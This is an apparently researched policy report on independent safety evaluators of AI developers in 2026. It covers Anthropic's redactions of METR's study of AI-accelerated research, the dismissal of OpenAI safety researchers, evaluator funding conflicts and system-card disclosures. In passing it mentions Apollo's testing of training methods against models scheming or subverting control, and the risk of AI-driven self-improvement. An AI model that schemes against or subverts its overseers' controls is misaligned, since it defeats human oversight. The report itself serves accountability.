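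OpenAI has also promised public reports from its four assessors, but it handles disputes differently from Anthropic. Anthropic has the final word on its redactions, but METR can publicly question them, which embarrasses the company if they look excessive. Transluce can appeal as far as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The committee might overrule a cautious lawyer, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the decision stays within OpenAI's own governance.

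Companies can also affect when a report appears. METR and Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's internal monitoring on 21 July 2026, and METR's publications list dates the public account to 22 October. Some delay makes sense because describing an unfixed flaw would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. Agreeing on a publication date in advance would give the company time to fix flaws without letting it postpone the report indefinitely.

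Anthropic has tolerated blunt criticism. In its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR's October review of part of Anthropic's August risk report was milder. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

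On 5 November 2026 METR published its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to slow it down. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, dangerous capabilities could appear with little warning.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes their report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors). METR's staff saw test scores for the company's unreleased models, records of the computing power used in training, data on training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

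Even before any redaction, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers to collect data, do analysis and comment on the work. It had good reason to use them, since it considered them the company's best-informed people on the subject, but they worked for the company under examination.

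METR concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

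METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, a company now moving at twice its old pace would move at only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. Even accurate answers wouldn't show that the whole company was moving 12 times as fast, because a researcher who writes code quickly may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

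METR might have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It might also have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

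Before the assessment, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra, another METR employee, went further. She said publicly that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety framework, she thought the company had already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

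### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR also published a table of the main evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR said this table and other notes cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had told it to remove.

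The public text, together with press accounts and Anthropic's comments, shows roughly where the gaps are:

| Subject | What METR published | What readers can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | About double, with a range and the growth of Anthropic's index | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Cause of the acceleration | Mostly AI, with a summary of interviews and surveys | Exactly what is driving it |
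| Possible bottlenecks | No significant ones seen for the next 12 months | The analysis of individual bottlenecks |
| Data METR saw | A summary list | The detailed description |

The bottleneck analysis may be the greatest loss. The index offers some evidence about how fast Anthropic has been progressing, but it can't show whether the company will soon run short of data or computing power. METR was unsure about this, so other specialists might well have read the same evidence differently.

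METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. This reliance matters more because much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

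### Two agreements with different redaction rights

Anthropic had two arrangements with different publication terms. It could remove any non-public information from the research assessment, but its announcement of 15 October said it could require only narrowly defined redactions from the embedded evaluators. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the research assessment "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

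Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that the categories of information that can be withheld are limited and defined in advance for the embedded team. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. Under these terms, METR's assessment of Anthropic's research would probably have omitted less, because figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models are not customer data, are usually not legally privileged, and only some of them would reveal a model's architecture.

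But the press accounts may not give the full list, and Anthropic could interpret "architecture" broadly. Anthropic could also have voluntarily applied the narrower terms to the research assessment, which finished two weeks after the announcement, but it chose to use its older, broader right.

The embedded team's reports will be the best evidence of how narrow the categories are. METR released reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but as of 23 November its list of publications didn't identify any report as the embedded team's work.

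### Trade secrets and help to rivals

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If other developers accelerated too, the risks that worried METR would get worse.

This is a good argument for hiding a training technique that a rival could copy. It is less convincing for hiding a rough measure of how much a technique has helped, though even that might tell rivals where to look. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders who can't see the removed text can't tell how much of it Anthropic cut for safety and how much for business.

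A person familiar with the laboratories' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. This overlap will become more common as evaluators get deeper access. The GPT-5 redactions in 2025 did not affect METR's conclusions, but those conclusions came from a much narrower investigation. By November 2026 METR was studying how Anthropic improves its models, which is what the company most wants to hide from competitors.

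Companies also worry about accidental leaks and theft. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive separate even inside the organisation. Attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026, and later probed its public computer systems for weaknesses. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. Such incidents are a good reason for evaluators to be careful about what they store on their own computers, but they have little bearing on what a finished report should contain.

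METR published its own principles on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. These requests are modest, since a heavily redacted report could satisfy them as long as readers knew how much was missing. The November report largely meets that standard. METR says the report fails a harder test, which it calls transparency about the evidence, because readers can't assess the evidence and reach their own conclusions.

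Someone else could read the full version without making it public. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. He supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less dramatic option would be for a second evaluator or a government institute to read the full version confidentially, which could still reveal whether METR's interpretation was reasonable. It would also avoid giving rivals the roadmap that McCandlish fears.

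### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators learn much of what they report from a company's staff, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's staff had a new reason to be careful. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways" with three people. In its statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment.

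The Journal reported that the alleged misconduct included passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports didn't identify the material or the organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, even though "talking to METR" was his job.

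The three researchers wrote an open letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

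OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found clear policy violations and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their statement, which also says that many OpenAI researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

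The two accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have objected to how Korbak spoke to METR, as he says, and he may also have shared something the company's rules prohibited. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared and what permission they had, and neither side has made that public. OpenAI says it doesn't want a back and forth over individual employment matters, which is normal for an employer but leaves outsiders unable to judge.

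The dismissal affects other employees largely regardless of who is right. Someone at OpenAI who is thinking of telling an evaluator about a problem knows that the company dismissed a researcher whose job included talking to METR, but doesn't know exactly what he did wrong, so the safest course is to say as little as possible. The limits on whom Apollo may talk to in private make this worse.

OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may share with assessors. Anthropic has done something like this for METR's embedded team. Private interviews like those METR proposed would also help, particularly employees with concerns about their own manager.

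## Who pays the evaluators and how independent they are

An evaluator that sees everything and can publish freely may still have reasons to go easy on a company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in October 2026 that to a degree "the problem, as always, is money", because evaluators need a workable business model and someone to pay them. By then Anthropic had agreed to pay one evaluator, Accenture, and was also dealing with METR, which refuses developers' money, but neither arrangement settles whether the evaluator is independent.

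### How evaluators come to depend on developers

An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer may soften a report so that the developer renews the contract. Even if the fees are small, the evaluator may have other business with the developer that it doesn't want to lose. The evaluator or its donors may also own shares in the developer, and a damning report could lower their value.

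An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking money from it. Most evaluators can't examine a frontier model unless its developer lets them, so a nonprofit may worry about whether the developer will invite it back. The nonprofit's staff may also have friends at the company or hope to work there.

The developer usually also chooses the evaluator, and Reuters reports that experts consider this a threat to independence. The choice can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. For example, if five honest evaluators differ in how strict they are and the developer hires the most lenient, the public gets a lenient report.

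### Four ways to pay

Direct payment by the developer is the quickest to arrange, but it lets the developer end the work by not renewing the contract. For example, an evaluator might expect to receive $10 million a year for five more years. If publishing a harsh report raises the chance of losing all of that money from 10% to 40%, it costs the evaluator $15 million on average (30% of $50 million). An evaluator with many clients would depend less on each one, but there are only a few frontier developers.

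An evaluator funded by donations wouldn't lose that $15 million, but it has to keep its donors satisfied instead. They can end the work by withdrawing their support, and they may have interests of their own. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for the amount of evaluation needed.

One proposal is a pool, called the AI Assessment Fund, into which frontier developers would pay. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first money. An evaluator paid from a pool has less to fear from any single developer, as long as that developer can't reduce its contribution after a bad report. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body, and if it also chose the evaluators, its members might all prefer lenient ones. A voluntary pool could also shrink, since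 each developer would benefit from the others' contributions whether or not it contributed.

Someone other than the developer could choose the evaluator. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends accrediting evaluators and having brokers connect them with AI companies. If brokers assigned evaluators rather than just introducing them, developers could not shop around for a lenient one.

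Governments can pay for evaluation by running their own institutes, hiring contractors or giving grants. Developers then don't control the evaluator's income, but the government can cut the budget or change the institute's priorities. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race may not welcome alarming results about their models.

Under all four models, a developer that takes part voluntarily can end an evaluation by refusing access, so changing who pays solves only part of the problem.

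### The Accenture agreement

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei pledged to admit evaluators, Anthropic announced that Accenture would be one of them. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in "building capacity in this area" over five years.

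Anthropic described its $1 billion as an expected investment, and some of the money could go to other evaluators, so the full sum should not be read as a fee. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) estimates the commitment at about $200 million a year from each company, and calls that a rounding error next to Accenture's revenue of $18.72 billion in the quarter to the end of May.

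Accenture's own $1 billion suggests that it expects evaluation to become a substantial business. The agreement lets it offer the same service to other developers, who will presumably notice how it treats Anthropic. A reputation for toughness may deter customers while developers choose their own evaluators, though it could help Accenture if governments or investors made the choice.

Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found that Claude was dangerous, Accenture's consultants would have to explain to clients why they had recommended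 it. Losing that business might hurt Accenture more than losing the evaluation fees.

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The OpenAI partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture would have much the same conflict of interest if it evaluated OpenAI.

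There are still reasons to involve Accenture. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, and Accenture has its own reasons to learn about Claude's faults because thousands of its people work with the model. Faculty may also still have fairly independent habits, since Accenture only finished buying the firm in March 2026.

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic as saying that it will pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Until such sources exist, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

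Pooled funding would fix only the fees, however. Accenture would still sell services built on Claude, and Anthropic would still have chosen it.

### What Enron suggests about paying auditors

Financial auditors have long taken fees from the companies they examine. In 2000, Enron, an American energy company that collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen therefore risked losing both the audit and the other work if it challenged Enron's accounts.

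Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which still lets companies pay their auditors. It bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires a committee of independent board members, rather than executives, to hire the auditor. It also set up a public body to inspect auditors' work. Legislators evidently thought a company could pay its own auditor as long as the auditor had less other business to lose and the executives couldn't dismiss it.

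By that standard, the worst feature of the Accenture agreement is the consulting business. Anthropic could improve matters without waiting for a pool by hiring evaluators that don't sell its products and having independent directors appoint them. (Accenture, as it happens, began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, though it had separated before Enron collapsed.)

### METR's donors and friends

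METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and in September Anthropic was discussing embedded work that METR would do at its own expense. Anthropic can therefore end METR's access without reducing its income. However, Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that developers give METR substantial free use of their models for testing. That could be worth a lot, given that the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack cost about $400,000.

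Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it doesn't take companies' money, which addresses the concern about direct payment but not the concerns about investors who are also donors or about friendships.

METR has disclosed some of these ties itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR was also working from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if the same rules applied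 to it.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had invested in Anthropic. Two days after Amodei's September essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that this stake helps to fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit, and the head of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares hadn't gone to his organisation.

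Even if Bass is right about the chain, its effect on METR may be small. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a harsh report lowered the valuation by 1%, the stake would lose about $77 million. A foundation might care, but METR would lose money only if the foundation then gave it less. Anthropic also has a family connection to Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela.

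Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to most of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked for a philanthropic organisation, and later co-founded Guidelight, a Forum member. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

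Bak-Coleman also uses METR's own conflict-of-interest policy to criticize it. Under the policy, METR imagines publishing every potential conflict of the staff working on an assessment, then asks whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the result. Bak-Coleman applies this test more broadly than METR does, to the whole network of donors and employers.

The public may well distrust such a network, and Bak-Coleman is right that trust matters to oversight. But the connections he describes don't show which way evaluators would lean. Donors who fear AI might want alarming findings, while those with a stake in Anthropic might want reassuring ones. METR's blunt review of Anthropic's February risk report is some evidence that it can criticise the company. Perhaps the more likely problem is that people with similar training and worries overlook the same risks.

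Gyges' other objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. This is harder to answer, because Anthropic would keep that power even if METR's funding and friendships became completely independent.

### OpenAI's assessors

Transluce is a nonprofit that seeks donations, and it has published a policy on independence and transparency. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. This work is useful, but helping a company's engineers debug a product isn't usually considered independent.

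Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day buy it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several earlier research projects Apollo did with OpenAI, including one that tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. Apollo will now examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. Its experience should help, but it may find it awkward to discover that a method it studied with OpenAI doesn't work.

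The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". In other industries, a cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. That reduces the temptation to please a future employer, but the company still chooses its evaluators.

### The open letter and AEF-1

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed in a personal capacity, so some signatories would benefit from the access and secure funding they were requesting.

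The letter has five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be meaningfully independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier companies shouldn't own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may redact only to protect certain critical interests, and only within a time limit.
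4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding if they reach them.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The first condition allows a developer to pay an evaluator as long as the amount doesn't depend on the findings. Accenture could take Anthropic's fees and still meet this condition. It fails because of its other business with Anthropic.

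The table compares the arrangements with the letter, using the terms known by November 2026.

| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fails: large commercial partnership | Appears to meet the stated minimum; donors and friendships remain in dispute | Varies: Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators who can disagree | Anthropic plans to use several | Same | Four organisations, but with mostly separate questions |
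| Openness | Doubtful: Anthropic reserved approval of new evaluators' reports | Largely meets it: narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Partly: OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Protection from retaliation | Weak: Anthropic controls both fees and access | Better: METR has its own money, but Anthropic controls access | Weak on access, which OpenAI controls |
| Senior employees' access | Not yet in October | Close, but without model architecture | Short, by Transluce's own account |

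METR's arrangement comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it doesn't fully meet the fifth. The letter's exception for other people's data doesn't cover a model's architecture, which belongs to Anthropic.

A company can give evaluators access and still limit what they publish. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, but Apollo wouldn't have the full editorial control that the signatories wanted.

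The signatories hoped that conditions like theirs would become standardised and enforceable, and cited the AEF-1 standard as an example. They named a mental health evaluation by Transluce, METR's spring report on four developers and SecureBio's principles as early cases of adoption. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI both exceed AEF-1's guideline of 20 business days, and METR's work at Anthropic has no fixed end. SecureBio's four days with Astra fell far short of the guideline, which shows that an evaluator can adopt a standard without being able to make a developer follow it.

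### Whether there are enough evaluators

Apart from Accenture, the evaluators are far smaller than the companies they examine. METR had about 35 staff in September 2026. According to Protos, METR announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. Protos doubles this to get $142 million a year, which is doubtful because commitments can cover several years and donors may not repeat them.

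The $71 million is a lot for a nonprofit of that size, but Anthropic expects to invest about that much in evaluation capacity every four months. Money also can't quickly produce experienced evaluators. The people METR would most like to hire can often work for a developer instead, and hiring from developers would add to the ties its critics dislike.

Accenture could probably expand much faster, which makes it attractive despite its conflicts of interest. A rule that excluded every evaluator with commercial or personal ties to developers might leave almost nobody to do the work in 2027. A weaker rule could allow ties through former employees and shared donors if evaluators disclosed them, but exclude companies that sell the developer's products.

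If METR had teams at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as large as its six-person team at Anthropic, it would need 30 people across the five companies, nearly its entire September staff.

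## What companies publish about their own safety work

Because there are so few evaluators, most of what the public knows about a frontier model comes from documents its developer wrote. Readers can use these documents to spot contradictions and hold the company to what it has said, but they will find it much harder to tell what the company left out.

### The documents

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | What it can reveal | Who checks it |
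|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Usually with the model | Test results and safeguards for that model | Mainly the developer; outside testers may supply some results |
| Safety framework | The developer | Before the models it covers, with later revisions | Which capabilities count as dangerous, and the promised response | Readers, by comparing it with the company's conduct |
| Risk report | The developer | Periodically | Risks across the company, including internal use | Sometimes an outside reviewer, such as METR at Anthropic |
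| Incident report | The developer, the victim or an investigator | After something goes wrong | What failed and how long it took anyone to notice | Anyone with access to the logs |
| Safety case | Usually the developer | Before a decision such as release | How the evidence supports the conclusion | A reviewer who tests each step |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer might argue that its model won't help an amateur make a biological weapon because filters block dangerous questions and amateurs can't get around them. Each step needs its own evidence, so a reader who rejects one can identify where they think the argument fails. A system card can contain far more test results without making clear which ones the conclusion depends on.

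System cards do contain unflattering results. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 probably couldn't help make novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". OpenAI keeps a dated log of corrections to its GPT-6 Astra card. On 22 September 2026, it revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test on health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly.

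A company can publish a system card for a model it hasn't released to the public. Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview after deciding to give the model only to a limited set of partners. The card included sections on external testing and on how the company made its release decision.

The developer controls how a system card presents outsiders' findings. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, OpenAI wrote that it had "the final say for what content goes in System Cards", although it shows evaluators any summary of their work before publishing it. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a standard questionnaire, OpenAI promised to include outside findings only "where possible and relevant".

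### Following one claim in a system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company claimed it had measured no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its development work. In other words, AI wasn't yet doubling the speed at which Anthropic improved its models, at least not for long. The claim matters because a dramatic acceleration is a danger threshold in Anthropic's safety framework.

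The card's summary gives three reasons for thinking the threshold hadn't been reached:

1. Opus 5.5 is only as good at AI research as the earlier Mythos 5.1, or slightly better.
2. It is still far from replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.
3. Anthropic's internal measures of its own pace show no sustained doubling due to AI.

Readers can partly check the first reason by running public tests on Opus 5.5. The second is harder to check because it depends on what Anthropic's staff do at work. For the third, readers must rely almost entirely on the company's word. They can't see all the internal data, and they would also need to know how Anthropic separated AI's contribution from that of other factors, such as more computing power, and how long an acceleration must last to count as "sustained".

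Anthropic added that "external testing" had produced consistent findings, but didn't name the tester in that passage. It had named METR when it made a similar claim about Claude Fable 5.1. METR's support is worth having, but "consistent" is a weak word, because a finding that a model couldn't do a researcher's job would be consistent with AI speeding up the company by either 20% or 90%. Testing the model can't show which, because the speedup also depends on how the company uses it.

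METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research comes much closer to testing the claim. The table takes METR's central estimate of the pace and the two ends of its range, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If the other 20% would have happened anyway, we can work out how much AI multiplied the company's speed:

| Pace compared with before | Pace without AI's contribution | Speedup from AI |
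|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

Anthropic's claim is therefore compatible with METR's central estimate but not with the top of its range. This comparison is rough because METR was very unsure about the 80%, its estimate was for October, and Anthropic may calculate AI's share differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

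Anthropic's wording also changed over the year. It wrote in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card that the model's AI research capabilities were on the expected trendline, and for Fable 5.1 that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". The Opus 5.5 card's comparison with a fixed 2× is more informative, because a model can follow a trend that has become dangerously steep. The claim was probably defensible, but readers of the card's summary couldn't tell how close the company might be to the threshold.

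### Five developers compared

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models in November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* mentions the system card OpenAI published for GPT-6.2. The public evidence on the five companies covers different models and dates, so the table gives the model or date for each answer.

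| Company | Card at release? | Outside evaluators named? | Internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for Opus 5.5 | Yes: METR for Fable 5.1, UK AISI for Opus 5 | Yes: effect on the pace of its own research |
| OpenAI | Yes, for GPT-5.6 | Yes, for o3 in 2025 | Partly: GPT-5.6 card assesses capability for AI self-improvement |
| Google | Late for Gemini 2.5; Gemini 3.8 Flash has a card | US government testing announced for Gemini 4 Carbon | Covered in its safety framework |
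| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 has a card; timing not established | Not established | Framework includes loss-of-control provisions |
| xAI | Not established for Grok 4.7 | No outside pre-release tests, by its own account in 2025 | No data on AI research capabilities by June 2026 |

Anthropic used UK AISI's tests to support its account of Opus 5's hacking abilities. Earlier, in the 2025 survey, OpenAI said that the US and UK AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. The longest test lasted more than two weeks.

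Google's announcement of government testing offers less to check. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the company emphasised its work with the US government on pre-release tests and gave cyber defenders access first. Readers learn from this that testing took place, but not what the testers found. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns system cards into trading cards, includes Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, so Google and Meta do publish system cards for at least some recent models.

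The most serious gap in these disclosures is internal use. A capability test for self-improvement shows whether a model could help build its successor, but not how many agents run inside the company or what they are allowed to change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. A model card published at release would come too late to meet this recommendation.

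### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 before publishing its model card and technical report. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the delay was significant. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Google told TechCrunch in April 2025 that it considered Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental release and would publish the model card when the model became generally available.

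This explanation has some merit, because an early version may change and a final card would soon be out of date. But members of the public could already use the model, and calling it experimental didn't make it less capable. OpenAI later showed that a company can document an early release. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, when OpenAI was offering the model to only a small group of partners at the US government's request. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July.

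Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI. A technical report typically explains how a company built a model, so the public misses different information when it is absent than when a safety card is. Anyone could download Llama 4 and study its behaviour, but they couldn't learn from the weights exactly what data Meta had used or which safety tests it had run.

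A company can also publish a card that doesn't cover every version of a model, as OpenAI did when its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking left out GPT-5.4 Pro. This is a smaller omission than publishing nothing, since the models are related, but Pro users had to guess how far the results applied to their model.

### Stanford's transparency index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024, and 41 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. In that edition, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

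The index covers much more than safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* applies it to OpenAI's o3. OpenAI earned one point on the first 29 indicators, which concern data, computing power and environmental impact. The point was for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI received nothing for writing that it used "rigorous filtering" on its training data, which gave no substantive detail, or for partially describing where the data came from.

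This strictness makes it harder for a company to score well with vague statements. But five outside organisations tested o3 before release, so the public knew rather more about how dangerous it was than about how OpenAI made it, which was very little. A single transparency score hides that difference, and IBM's 95 isn't evidence that its models are safer than OpenAI's.

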